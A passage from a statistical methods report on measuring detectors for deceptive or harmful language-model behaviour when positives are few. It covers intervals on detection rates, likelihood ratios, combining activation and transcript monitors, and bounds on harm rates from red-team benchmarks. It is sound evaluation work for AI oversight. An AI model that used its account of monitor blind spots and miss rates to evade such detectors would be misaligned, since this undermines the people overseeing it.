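The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 cases, so a team would get none for the ten positives of the headline split. Arawjo says he needed a cutoff to focus the analysis, and gives two loose reasons for choosing 15. In the simulations, tests that compare systems had the most trouble at about 15 cases, where they struggled to control false positives without losing their power to detect real differences. Earlier work also found that corrections for the bias of an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, perform poorly with very few human labels.

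Neither reason applies to an interval on a single rate. The same paper's appendix recommends the Wilson interval for samples from 10 to 100, and the exact calculations above show that it performs acceptably with a sample of ten. So the floor makes sense for comparisons and judge corrections, but it is too strict for a detection rate.

There are still reasons to require a minimum number of positives. Readers remember "90%" and forget "60% to 98%", and a formal-looking interval can make a weak test seem more credible than it is. Very small sets of positives are also more likely to be unrepresentative, for example because they all come from one incident or were labelled by one person, and the interval doesn't account for that. Finally, a fixed minimum gives teams a reason to collect more cases.

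But a team with only ten positives will probably publish its result anyway. If its software withholds the interval, the team will report only the 90%, which is the most misleading way to present the result. A wide interval is still informative. Detecting nine of ten positives is enough to rule out a true detection rate of 50%, which may be all that an early research decision requires. Even detecting three of three rules out true rates below 37%, with 95% confidence.

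A minimum number of cases is better used to limit what a report concludes, as Gao's minimum of 40 positives did in the first section. A team with ten positives can report the counts and the Wilson interval without calling the detector validated. For a detection rate, the minimum should apply to the number of positives alone.

### Perfect scores and the rule of three

Suppose the detector had caught all ten test positives. The upper end of any sensible interval is then 100%, and the only open question is how low the true rate could be. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on that side. A detector with true rate *L* catches *n* independent positives in a row with probability *L*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

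$$L^n=0.05,\qquad L=0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten positives, *L* is 0.74. A detector that misses a quarter of positives would still detect all ten in about one test in twenty.

The usual shortcut follows from the same equation. Write *m* = 1 − *L* for the largest plausible miss rate, so that (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *m*) = −3.00, to two decimal places. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, and so

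$$m\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a detector catches all *n* known positives, its true miss rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule overestimates the upper limit when *n* is small. It gives 30% for 10 positives, where the exact limit is 26%, and 10% for 30 positives, where the exact limit is 9.5%.

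The two-sided methods give noticeably different intervals for a perfect score. For 10 of 10, the lower end is 0.68 with Agresti-Coull, 0.69 with Clopper-Pearson, 0.72 with Wilson and 0.78 with Jeffreys. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys figure too high and replace it with the Clopper-Pearson figure in their modified Jeffreys interval. There is little reason to use anything but an exact method here, since the 10 of 10 case takes one line to calculate.

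A perfect score is much weaker evidence when positives share sources. If all 30 positives in the worked example were independent, catching all 30 would give a lower bound of 0.905 on the detection rate. If the detector always caught either all or none of a source's cases, the result would be equivalent to five catches out of five, one per source, and the bound would fall to 0.55.

### How many positives a claim needs

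Solving the equation for *n* gives the number of positives that a claim requires. To support "at least 90%" with no misses, 0.9ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29 positives. The same calculation gives 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. Under the exact one-sided bound, each miss raises the number required.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
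|---|---|---|---|
| Catches at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Catches at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Catches at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

With 30 positives, the team could have claimed a detection rate of at least 90% only if the detector had caught all of them. It caught 21, so the lower bound is 53%.

These are the smallest numbers that could support the claim, and a team that plans for the minimum will probably fail to support it. A detector with a true rate of 95% does catch at least 90% of positives, but it has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Allowing two misses in 61 raises its chance of passing to 41%. For an 80% chance, the team would need about 180 positives and could allow up to 11 misses. The team should choose both numbers before the test. If it keeps adding cases until the count meets one of the targets, the risk of error is no longer limited to 5%.

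A team that wants to estimate the detection rate, rather than show that it exceeds a threshold, needs a different calculation. The standard planning formula for a margin of *e* either way is *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *p* is a guess at the true rate. Lu calculates that a rate of 10% and a margin of ten points require 35 cases, and by symmetry a detection rate of 90% requires the same number. A margin of five points requires 139. A detector with a true rate near 70% needs more positives, 81 for a margin of ten points and 323 for five, because results vary most when the rate is near 50%. A study of transcript scanners, discussed in a later section, estimates that 100 positives give a margin of about 8.5 points either way. The planning formula comes from the Wald interval, but the interval's faults matter little here because the guess at the true rate is usually the larger source of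 error.

### Clean results in red-team tests

The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a language model before real attackers do. A harmful response counts as a miss, and a test with no harmful responses corresponds to a perfect score. Kaur calculates the bound for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful response to any of them, its true harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% (about one in 174) with 95% confidence. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test set she reviewed, the bound falls to 0.14%.

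Whether that is good enough depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would get a clean result by luck.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

To keep this probability below 5%, a test needs 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, the same number that supports a detection rate of 99%. Seven of the eight test sets she examined are that large, so existing sets are adequate for common harms. For a harm rate of 0.1%, a test needs 2,995 prompts. None of the eight sets has that many, so existing sets are far too small for rare catastrophic harms.

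Kaur uses this result to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. On 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%, so it is evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

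All these figures assume independent trials, and Kaur finds that published tests often obscure this. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each building on the answer to the last, that is one trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, so the figure describes the share of prompts that can draw out a harmful response. A user would care about the share of responses that are harmful, and the card does not give the counts needed to calculate it.

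The bound also covers only prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were roughly three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That is unsurprising for sets designed to imitate attackers, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A detector team has the same problem if its positives come from a few scripted scenarios, because a perfect score on those does not bound the miss rate in other scenarios.

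### Choosing an interval

The choice between a two-sided interval and a one-sided bound should depend on the claim being made. "The detector catches about 90% of positives" needs a two-sided interval because the true rate could be higher or lower. A lower bound is enough for "the detector catches at least 60%", which is wrong only if the true rate is below 60%. For 9 detections out of 10 positives, the exact two-sided interval starts at 0.55 and the exact one-sided lower bound is 0.61. The one-sided figure is higher only because it allows a 5% risk of error on the low side instead of 2.5%, so a team should choose which to use before it sees the result, and report that choice.

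Wilson is a poor choice for a one-sided claim about a good detector. For 9 of 10, its one-sided lower bound is 0.65, but a detector with a true rate of 65% would get nine or more catches about 9% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. Brown and colleagues explain that the errors caused by the skew of the binomial distribution partly offset each other in a two-sided interval, but nothing offsets the error in a one-sided bound. The exact bound avoids this problem, and it is appropriately conservative when someone will rely on the detector to meet a minimum standard.

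| Claim | Interval | Sides | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detection rate is about this high, from 40 positives or fewer | Wilson or Jeffreys | Two | 9 of 10: 0.60–0.98 (Wilson) |
| The same, from more than 40 positives | Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti-Coull | Two | None |
| The same, but coverage must never fall below 95% | Clopper-Pearson | Two | 9 of 10: 0.55–1.00 |
| The same, from positives that share sources | Wilson with the effective number, at several correlations, or a beta-binomial model | Two | 21 of 30 at a correlation of 0.5: 0.38–0.90 |
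| The detector catches at least this share | Clopper-Pearson lower bound | One | 9 of 10: 0.61; 21 of 30: 0.53 |
| The detector has missed none so far | 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 1 − 3/*n* | One | 10 of 10: 0.74 |
| The false-alarm rate is at most this high | Clopper-Pearson upper bound | One | 20 of 1,000: 2.9% |

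## Likelihood ratios: what a flag and a missing flag tell you

An interval on the detection rate gives a range for how often a detector catches a positive. But a reviewer looking at a flagged conversation needs to know how likely it is to be a positive, and needs the same probability for an unflagged conversation when deciding whether to leave it alone. Reviewers can use likelihood ratios to work out both probabilities.

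The positive likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In the headline split it is 0.90/0.02 = 45, so the detector is 45 times as likely to flag a positive as a negative. The negative likelihood ratio is the miss rate divided by the share of negatives left unflagged. Here it is 0.10/0.98 ≈ 0.10, so the detector is about a tenth as likely to leave a positive unflagged as a negative. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* repeats a medical convention that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a condition and a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence against it.

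### From prior odds to posterior odds

Odds compare the chance that a case is positive with the chance that it is not. A base rate of 1 in 20 means odds of 1 to 19. With base rate *b*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*, Bayes' rule gives two probabilities for a flagged case:

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{bD}{P(\text{flag})},\qquad P(\text{negative}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{(1-b)F}{P(\text{flag})}.$$

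Dividing the first by the second cancels the overall chance of a flag:

$$\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{negative}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{D}{F}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after the result. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the positive likelihood ratio. For an unflagged case, the same steps give the prior odds times the negative likelihood ratio. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

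The test part of the headline split has 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, so the prior odds are 0.01. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 45 gives posterior odds of 0.45 and a probability of 0.45/1.45 = 31%, which matches the precision of 9 in 29 from the first section.

### Carrying a ratio to a new base rate

Unlike precision (see the first section), a likelihood ratio doesn't change with the base rate, because each of its two rates uses cases from only one class.

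Breast screening shows how much precision depends on prevalence. *Binary diagnostic tests* uses data from 122,355 women in the Million Women Study who had a mammogram. Mammography detected 629 of 726 cancers and raised 3,885 false alarms among the 121,629 women without cancer, for a positive likelihood ratio of 27. Precision was 14% because only 0.6% of the women had cancer. With the same ratio, precision would be 56% in a group where 4.5% have cancer.

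This works only if the mix of positives and the mix of negatives stay the same. Suppose 800 of the team's 1,000 negatives are everyday conversations, which produce four false alarms in total, and the other 200 are fiction-writing sessions, which produce 16. If half of the negatives in real use are fiction, the false-alarm rate rises to 4.25% and the positive ratio drops from 45 to 21. The ratio also drops if most of the positives in real use are the kind of lie the detector handles badly.

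Whatever changes the base rate often also changes the kinds of positives and negatives the detector sees. For example, a team might run a keyword filter first and pass only suspicious conversations to the detector. That raises the base rate, but the negatives that pass the filter are those that look most like positives, so the detector will probably flag more than 2% of them. The team should then measure the false-alarm rate again on filtered negatives, which are usually easy to collect.

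### The logarithmic interval

A likelihood ratio cannot be negative and has no upper limit, so an interval that adds and subtracts the same margin fits it badly. *Likelihood ratios with confidence* (Simel, Samsa and Matchar, 1991) gave a method that became standard in medicine. The method calculates an interval for the logarithm of the ratio, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two rates.

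Suppose the detector catches *x* of *n* positives and flags *y* of *m* negatives. The logarithm of an observed rate has a variance of roughly the rate's own variance divided by the rate squared. For the detection rate that is (1 − *D*)/(*nD*), and putting in the observed rate *x*/*n* turns it into 1/*x* − 1/*n*. The positives and negatives are separate samples, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln LR^+)\approx\Bigl(\frac1x-\frac1n\Bigr)+\Bigl(\frac1y-\frac1m\Bigr),$$

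$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln LR^-)\approx\Bigl(\frac1{n-x}-\frac1n\Bigr)+\Bigl(\frac1{m-y}-\frac1m\Bigr).$$

The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by an error factor to the ratio multiplied by it, and the error factor is

$$\exp\bigl(1.96\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}}\bigr).$$

For the positive ratio of the headline split, the variance is (1/9 − 1/10) + (1/20 − 1/1,000) = 0.011 + 0.049 = 0.060, which gives an error factor of 1.62 and an interval of 28 to 73. For the negative ratio, the variance is (1/1 − 1/10) + (1/980 − 1/1,000) = 0.90002, which gives an error factor of 6.4 and an interval of 0.016 to 0.66.

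| | 9 of 10 caught | 21 of 30 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Positive likelihood ratio | 45 (28–73) | 35 (21–57) |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.10 (0.016–0.66) | 0.31 (0.18–0.53) |

The second column assumes the same 20 false alarms among 1,000 negatives.

### Why a flag is easier to interpret than a missing flag

About four fifths of the positive ratio's variance in the headline split comes from the 20 false alarms, and the rest comes from the ten positives. The detection rate could be anywhere from 60% to 98%, but that range changes the ratio by a factor of less than two because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, which changes the ratio by a factor of more than two.

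A team can therefore estimate the positive ratio more precisely without finding any more positives. With 10,000 negatives and 200 false alarms, the interval would narrow from 28–73 to 35–58. Even a small test can show that a detector's flags are informative when the detector misses most positives. If it caught only three of the ten positives, with the same false alarms as in the original test, its positive ratio would be 15, with an interval from 5 to 42.

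The negative ratio depends almost entirely on the single miss. Its interval runs from very strong evidence against a positive to evidence that lowers the odds by only a third, and another 9,000 negatives would not change it. Ten positives are enough to show that a flag is informative, but they give little reason to trust a missing flag.

The same thing happens in published medical work. *Binary diagnostic tests* describes a trial of two spoken questions that family doctors in New Zealand used to screen for depression. The questions caught 28 of 29 patients with depression and wrongly flagged 129 of the 392 without it. The positive ratio was 2.9, with an interval from 2.5 to 3.4. The negative ratio was 0.05, which looks excellent, but its interval ran from 0.01 to 0.35 because it was based on one missed patient.

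With all 30 positives, the worked example has nine misses instead of one. The negative ratio rises to 0.31, so a missing flag looks less reassuring than it did in the headline result. But the interval is much narrower, and its upper end falls from 0.66 to 0.53. The positive ratio changes little.

Those intervals treat the 30 positives as independent, although they come from only five sources. If the within-source correlation is 0.5, the design effect from the second section, 3.5, multiplies the positives' part of the variance. The positive ratio's interval then widens only slightly, to 19 to 65, but the negative ratio's widens much more, to 0.11 to 0.85. Correlation among the negatives mainly affects the positive ratio. If the 1,000 negatives carry as much information as 345 independent ones, the interval for the headline's positive ratio becomes 21 to 97, while the interval for its negative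 ratio barely changes.

Simel and colleagues also used the interval to plan the size of a study. Suppose a team expects a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and wants the interval for the negative ratio to extend no higher than 0.2. The *n* positives then contribute 9/*n* to the variance. Solving for *n* gives 77 positives, of which the detector is expected to miss seven or eight.

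### Ratios for separate score bands

A ratio of 45 is an average over all flagged cases. A conversation that scores far above the threshold is usually stronger evidence than one that barely reaches it. The method of Simel and colleagues also works for results on an ordered scale. Each score band gets its own ratio, which is the share of all positives that fall in the band divided by the share of all negatives that do.

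Suppose that six of the nine catches but only two of the 20 false alarms fall in the top band. The ratio there is 0.6/0.002 = 300, and for the remaining flags it is 0.3/0.018 = 17. A reviewer would like to know this difference, but splitting the flags makes the estimates less precise. The top band's interval runs from 69 to about 1,300, and the lower band's from 6 to 48. With ten positives, the data can probably support at most two bands of flags, and the team should set the boundary between them before scoring, as it does with the threshold.

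### When some labels are wrong

The logarithmic interval also assumes that every label is right. Joseph and Gyorkos (1996), in *Inferences for Likelihood Ratios in the Absence of a “Gold Standard”*, show how much this can matter when positives are rare. They reanalysed a blood test for heart attacks in 773 patients, 51 of whom were diagnosed with one. The positive ratio was 1.58 and the negative ratio 0.69 if the diagnosis was always right, but 2.39 and 0.25 if it was right for only 95% of patients with a heart attack and 95% of those without.

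The reason is that 5% of a large group of healthy patients is a lot of people compared with 51 heart attacks. At that error rate, about 38 of the 51 patients labelled as having a heart attack would not have had one. Wrong labels mix the two groups together and pull both ratios towards 1, provided that the labelling errors are unrelated to the test. If the detector's own output influenced the labels, the ratios can move further from 1 instead, because the labels then agree with the detector too often.

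### The probability after a flag

The team multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio and converts the result to a probability. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the prior odds are 1/999, so a flag gives posterior odds of 45/999 and a probability of 4.3%. At a base rate of 1 in 20, a flag gives posterior odds of 45/19 and a probability of 70%. *Binary diagnostic tests* gets an interval for the probability by applying the same steps to both ends of the ratio's interval.

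| Base rate | Result | 9 of 10 caught | 21 of 30 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Flag | 4.3% (2.7%–6.8%) | 3.4% (2.1%–5.4%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | No flag | 0.010% (0.002%–0.066%) | 0.031% (0.018%–0.053%) |
| 1 in 20 | Flag | 70% (59%–79%) | 65% (53%–75%) |
| 1 in 20 | No flag | 0.5% (0.08%–3.3%) | 1.6% (0.9%–2.7%) |

Ten positives are enough for a team to conclude that most of its flags will be false alarms if it plans for a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and that most will be real if it plans for 1 in 20. Both conclusions hold whether the team uses the headline result or the full set of positives.

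The rows for a missing flag should be read more carefully. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an unflagged case has at most a 0.066% probability of being positive, but that is low mostly because the probability was only 0.1% before the detector ran. At 1 in 20, an unflagged case could have a probability of 3.3%, not far below the 5% it started with. In 10,000 unflagged cases, that would be about 330 missed positives, compared with about eight at the lower end of the interval.

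These intervals treat the base rate as known, but it is often poorly known. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, a ratio of exactly 45 gives a probability between 2.2% and 8.3%, a wider range than the uncertainty in the ratio produces. A report is more useful if it gives the ratio with its interval and a short table showing the probability at several base rates, so readers can use the rate that applies to them.

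### No misses, or no false alarms

If the detector catches all ten positives, the estimated negative likelihood ratio is zero and its variance formula divides by zero. If the detector raises no false alarms, the estimated positive likelihood ratio is infinite and its variance formula also divides by zero. At least four methods can still give a confidence limit in these cases.

The oldest fix adds one half to each of the four counts and then uses the logarithmic interval. For 10 of 10 positives caught and 20 of 1,000 negatives flagged, it gives a negative likelihood ratio of 0.046, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.70. The upper end is higher than the 0.66 for 9 of 10, so catching all 10 would count as weaker reassurance than catching 9. This happens because the logarithm stretches out the region near zero, where the data provide almost no information.

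Another approach divides the least favourable limit of the miss rate by that of the unflagged share of negatives. With 10 of 10 positives flagged, the upper Clopper-Pearson limit for the miss rate is 30.9%. The lower limit for the unflagged share is 96.9%, so the upper limit of the ratio is 0.32. Marill, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Negative Likelihood Ratio Confidence When Test Sensitivity is 100%*, point out that this is too cautious because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst at once. They conclude that any method that gives an interval as wide or wider is flawed.

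By that standard the logarithmic interval fails even when there is a miss. For 9 of 10, the extreme limits give an interval from 0.003 to 0.46, so the logarithmic upper end of 0.66 is too high. The formula is also called the Katz log interval, and Quantargo's *BinomRatioCI* traces it under that name to a 1978 paper. *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) lists it among the traditional methods that perform poorly unless samples are large.

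Score intervals extend Wilson's idea to ratios. For each candidate ratio, the method finds the best-fitting pair of rates with that ratio and rejects the candidate if the counts lie too far from that pair. The interval contains the candidates that are not rejected. The limits have no simple formula, and *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* warns that packages can give slightly different limits because they search for them step by step. For the negative ratio, the upper limit is 0.28 when the detector flags 10 of 10 positives. When it flags 9 of 10, the interval is 0.018 to 0.41, with an upper limit clearly lower than the logarithmic interval's but still far from reassuring. The interval for the positive ratio hardly changes, at 26 to 71.

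Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, gives an approximation to the score interval that needs no search and is calculated after adding one half to the counts. He reports that it was the best in a comparison of 73 intervals. For 10 of 10, it runs from 0.005 to 0.33.

Having no false alarms is less of a problem, because only a lower limit on the positive ratio is needed. Suppose the detector caught 9 of 10 positives and flagged none of the 1,000 negatives. Adding one half to each count gives a ratio of 1,729, but this number comes mostly from the added half and should not appear in a report. The lower limit is 107 by that method, 151 from the extreme limits and about 235 from the score interval. All three support the claim that a flag multiplies the odds by at least 100.

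### The bootstrap of Marill and colleagues

Since the ordinary bootstrap fails on a perfect score, Marill and colleagues replace the observed detection rate with a lower one. They use the lowest true rate that gives a perfect score at least a 50% chance, found by solving *p*ⁿ = 0.5, where *n* is the number of positives. This rate is 99.31% for 100 positives and 93.3% for ten. Their program draws 10,000 samples of positives from a binomial distribution with that rate, resamples the negatives as usual, and calculates a likelihood ratio from each pair. It corrects the resulting interval for skewness, repeats the whole procedure 50 times and averages the upper limits.

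In their main example, the test flags all 100 positives and 40 of the 100 negatives. The table shows their figures alongside those from the worked example. The two entries for adding one half and the last column were calculated for this report.

| Method | Upper limit for 100 of 100, with 40 of 100 negatives flagged | Upper limit for 10 of 10, with 20 of 1,000 negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Add one half, logarithmic interval | 0.13 | 0.70 |
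| Extreme limits of the two rates | 0.073 | 0.32 |
| Score intervals | 0.057 to 0.064 | 0.28 |
| Bootstrap | 0.048 | about 0.25 |

The score intervals for the first case differ because Marill and colleagues ran three programs that use slightly different versions of the score method. They consider the bootstrap's lower limit an advantage because an overly wide interval may lead doctors to order unnecessary tests.

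Part of the difference arises because the bootstrap behaves much like a one-sided bound with a 5% risk of error, while the other methods allow about 2.5% on that side. For 100 of 100, the exact one-sided 95% bound on the miss rate is 2.95%. Dividing this by the unflagged share of 60% gives 0.049, almost the same as the bootstrap's limit. Using a one-sided bound is defensible for a perfect score, where the lower end is zero in any case, but the close match means that the bootstrap gets little extra information from the data.

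### Can it be trusted with ten positives?

Marill and colleagues simulated tests with 20 to 1,000 positives, but none with ten. In each test, 60% of negatives were unflagged. The bootstrap interval's coverage ranged from 92% to 100%, and was at least 94% with 20 positives.

With ten positives, the small number of possible outcomes makes the upper limit unstable. At a true rate of 93.3%, 97.48% of the simulated samples have two misses or fewer, so the upper limit, which is set at the 97.5% point, falls at the boundary between two misses and three. Leaving aside the skewness correction, a single run will therefore return a limit of either about 0.2 or about 0.3, depending on the random draws. The figure of 0.25 in the table is an average of the two.

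A result with one miss is more worrying, because the program then returns to ordinary resampling. When 19 of 20 positives are caught, Marill and colleagues report an upper bootstrap limit of 0.31, against 0.42 to 0.44 for the score methods. In their setting, a ratio of 0.31 corresponds to a miss rate of 19%. A detector with that miss rate would still catch at least 19 of 20 positives in about 9% of tests, far above the 2.5% expected at one end of a 95% interval.

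This is consistent with the good coverage in the simulations, because errors at the two ends can offset each other, as they do in the Wilson interval. Laud, in *Equal-tailed confidence intervals for comparison of rates*, warns that most methods for comparing two rates have some bias of this kind, and finds that score intervals corrected for skewness do better. Only the upper end matters to someone relying on a missing flag, so an error there is more harmful than one at the lower end.

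The most direct evidence on ten positives comes from Flater, who ran the bootstrap program on a test that flagged one of ten positives and none of 90 negatives. A test that flagged one of the 100 cases at random would get this result one time in ten, so the interval for the positive ratio should include 1. The bootstrap interval began at 2.5, which would establish that a flag is informative. The extreme limits give an interval that begins at 0.06 and does include 1.

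With ten positives, a score interval is the better choice for the negative ratio, but the extreme limits are better when someone needs a cautious figure. The logarithmic interval is fine for the positive ratio if there are a reasonable number of false alarms.

### Multiplying the ratios of two detectors

A team with two detectors may want to combine their results. The posterior odds after the first flag can serve as the prior odds for the second, which suggests multiplying the two likelihood ratios. If the second detector also flags nine of ten positives and 20 of 1,000 negatives, two flags would seem to multiply the odds by 45 × 45 = 2,025. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that would raise the probability of a positive to 67%.

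The exact ratio for a flag from both detectors A and B is

$$LR_{AB}=\frac{P(A\mid +)}{P(A\mid -)}\times\frac{P(B\mid A,+)}{P(B\mid A,-)},$$

where + and − stand for a positive and a negative case. The first factor is A's own ratio. The second is B's ratio among the cases that A has already flagged, and it equals B's ordinary ratio in general only if the two detectors' errors are independent given the truth. Among negatives, a false alarm from A must not make one from B any likelier, and among positives the same must hold for misses.

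If the second detector is an exact copy of the first, its flag adds no information, so the combined likelihood ratio is still 45, and the product of 2,025 is wrong. Real pairs fall between this case and full independence. Two classifiers that read the same model's activations and learned from the same examples will probably make mistakes on the same conversations. A classifier on activations and a monitor that reads the transcript may share fewer mistakes, but this needs to be measured.

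*Binary diagnostic tests* has data from 548 men in Granada who each took two tests for coronary heart disease. Both tests flagged 152 of the 212 men with the disease and 25 of the 336 without it, which gives a joint likelihood ratio of 9.6. Multiplying the two tests' separate positive ratios, 7.7 and 7.0, would give 54. If the tests' errors had been independent, both tests would have flagged about four of the men without the disease instead of 25. After a flag from the first test, a flag from the second multiplied the odds of disease by about 1.3. When neither test flagged a man, the joint ratio was 0.20, which is weaker evidence against disease than the 0.06 obtained by multiplying the separate negative ratios.

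Some methods assume independence. Joseph and Gyorkos assumed it when they combined a blood test and a stool test for an intestinal parasite, and they note that correlated tests may give ratios closer to 1. Flater built a spam filter that multiplied one ratio for every word in its database. For each word, the filter used the end of the interval closer to 1, so that rare words would have little effect. On a standard collection of about 2,900 messages, it classified less accurately than the filter it was meant to improve. Moving each ratio closer to 1 allows for a small sample, but not for words that tend to occur together.

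It is safer to treat the pair as a single detector that flags a case only when both do, and to fill in a new two-by-two table for it. Suppose the two detectors miss different positives, so that only eight of the ten get both flags, and that ten of the 1,000 negatives also get both. The joint ratio is 0.8/0.01 = 80, with a logarithmic interval from 40 to 160. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, two flags then mean a probability of about 7%, far below 67%.

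A thousand negatives are enough for a team to tell whether two detectors tend to raise false alarms on the same cases, because independent errors would produce fewer than one shared false alarm on average in this example. Ten positives are too few to tell whether the detectors tend to miss the same cases. If each detector misses one of the ten, independent misses would fall on different cases nine times out of ten, and moderately related misses often would too. The team can report how much a second flag adds, but it has no good basis for multiplying the two negative likelihood ratios.

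## Reporting AUROC and detection at a low false-alarm rate

All the rates so far describe a detector at one threshold. Many papers instead report AUROC, a single figure that covers every threshold. AUROC is also very uncertain when positives are few, and even a precise AUROC may not show how the detector performs at the false-alarm rate its operators can tolerate.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

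A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. The curve starts with the threshold above every score, so the detector flags nothing. In a test with 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, each positive the threshold passes raises the curve by 10 percentage points, and each negative moves it 0.1 percentage points to the right. A perfect detector's curve rises to 100% before it moves right. If a detector scores cases at random, its curve follows the diagonal on average.

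AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank positives above negatives no better than chance, and 1 means every positive scores higher than every negative.

AUROC suits early research because it needs no threshold. Developers may not yet know how many false alarms they can accept, and a badly placed threshold can make a good detector look poor. Two detectors may score cases on different scales, so that they cannot share a threshold. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate.

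### How uncertain is an AUROC from ten positives?

Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the headline split. The ten positives and 1,000 negatives form 10,000 pairs, and the detector ranks 9,500 of them correctly. This estimate is less reliable than one from 10,000 independent observations, because a single low-scoring positive can make up to 1,000 pairs incorrect.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a variance that allows for this overlap. With *θ* for the AUROC, *n* for the number of positives and *m* for the number of negatives, it is

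$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(m-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{nm}.$$

*Q*₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. If the scores follow exponential distributions, both depend only on *θ*:

$$Q_1=\frac{\theta}{2-\theta},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

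For an AUROC of 0.95, *Q*₁ is 0.9048, *Q*₂ is 0.9256 and *θ*² is 0.9025. The three terms in the numerator are 0.05, 0.02 and 23.12. Dividing their sum by 10,000 gives a variance of 0.00232 and a standard error of 0.048.

Nearly all the variance comes from the third term. Its factor of *m* − 1 almost cancels the *m* in the denominator and leaves (*Q*₂ − *θ*²)/*n*, which depends only on the number of positives.

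| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Normal 95% interval | Logit 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.86–1.04 | 0.72–0.99 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.048 | 0.86–1.04 | 0.72–0.99 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.86–0.98 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.91–0.97 |

AUROC is the average, across positives, of the share of negatives that each positive outscores. With more negatives, the team can measure each share more precisely, but it still has only ten shares to average.

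The exponential shortcut can give an inaccurate standard error when positives are scarce. Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the score distributions made little difference to the standard error. But for 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, the shortcut gives 0.048, while the standard error would be 0.031 if the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width. A team that has the scores can instead calculate the variance directly from the share of negatives that each of the ten positives outscores.

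The formula also assumes independent cases. If the shares for positives from the same source had a correlation of 0.5, the 30 positives would again be equivalent to about 8.6 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 0.028 to about 0.052.

### Keeping the interval below 1

The normal interval for ten positives runs past 1, as the Wald interval did. The one for 30 positives does too, before rounding. A common remedy is to calculate the interval for the logit, ln(*θ*/(1 − *θ*)), which has no upper or lower limit, and then convert the ends back. On that scale the interval is

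$$\ln\frac{\hat\theta}{1-\hat\theta}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96\,\mathrm{SE}}{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}.$$

For ten positives this is 2.94 ± 1.99, or 0.96 to 4.93, which converts back to an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.993.

Another approach, suggested by Hanley and McNeil, is to calculate how many independent pairs would give the same standard error. Here that number is 0.0475/0.00232, or about 20, compared with the 10,000 pairs in the test. An exact binomial interval for 19 correct pairs out of 20 runs from 0.75 to 0.999, close to the logit result. Hanley and McNeil consider the symmetric interval unreliable when fewer than five of the equivalent pairs are in the wrong order, and this test has one.

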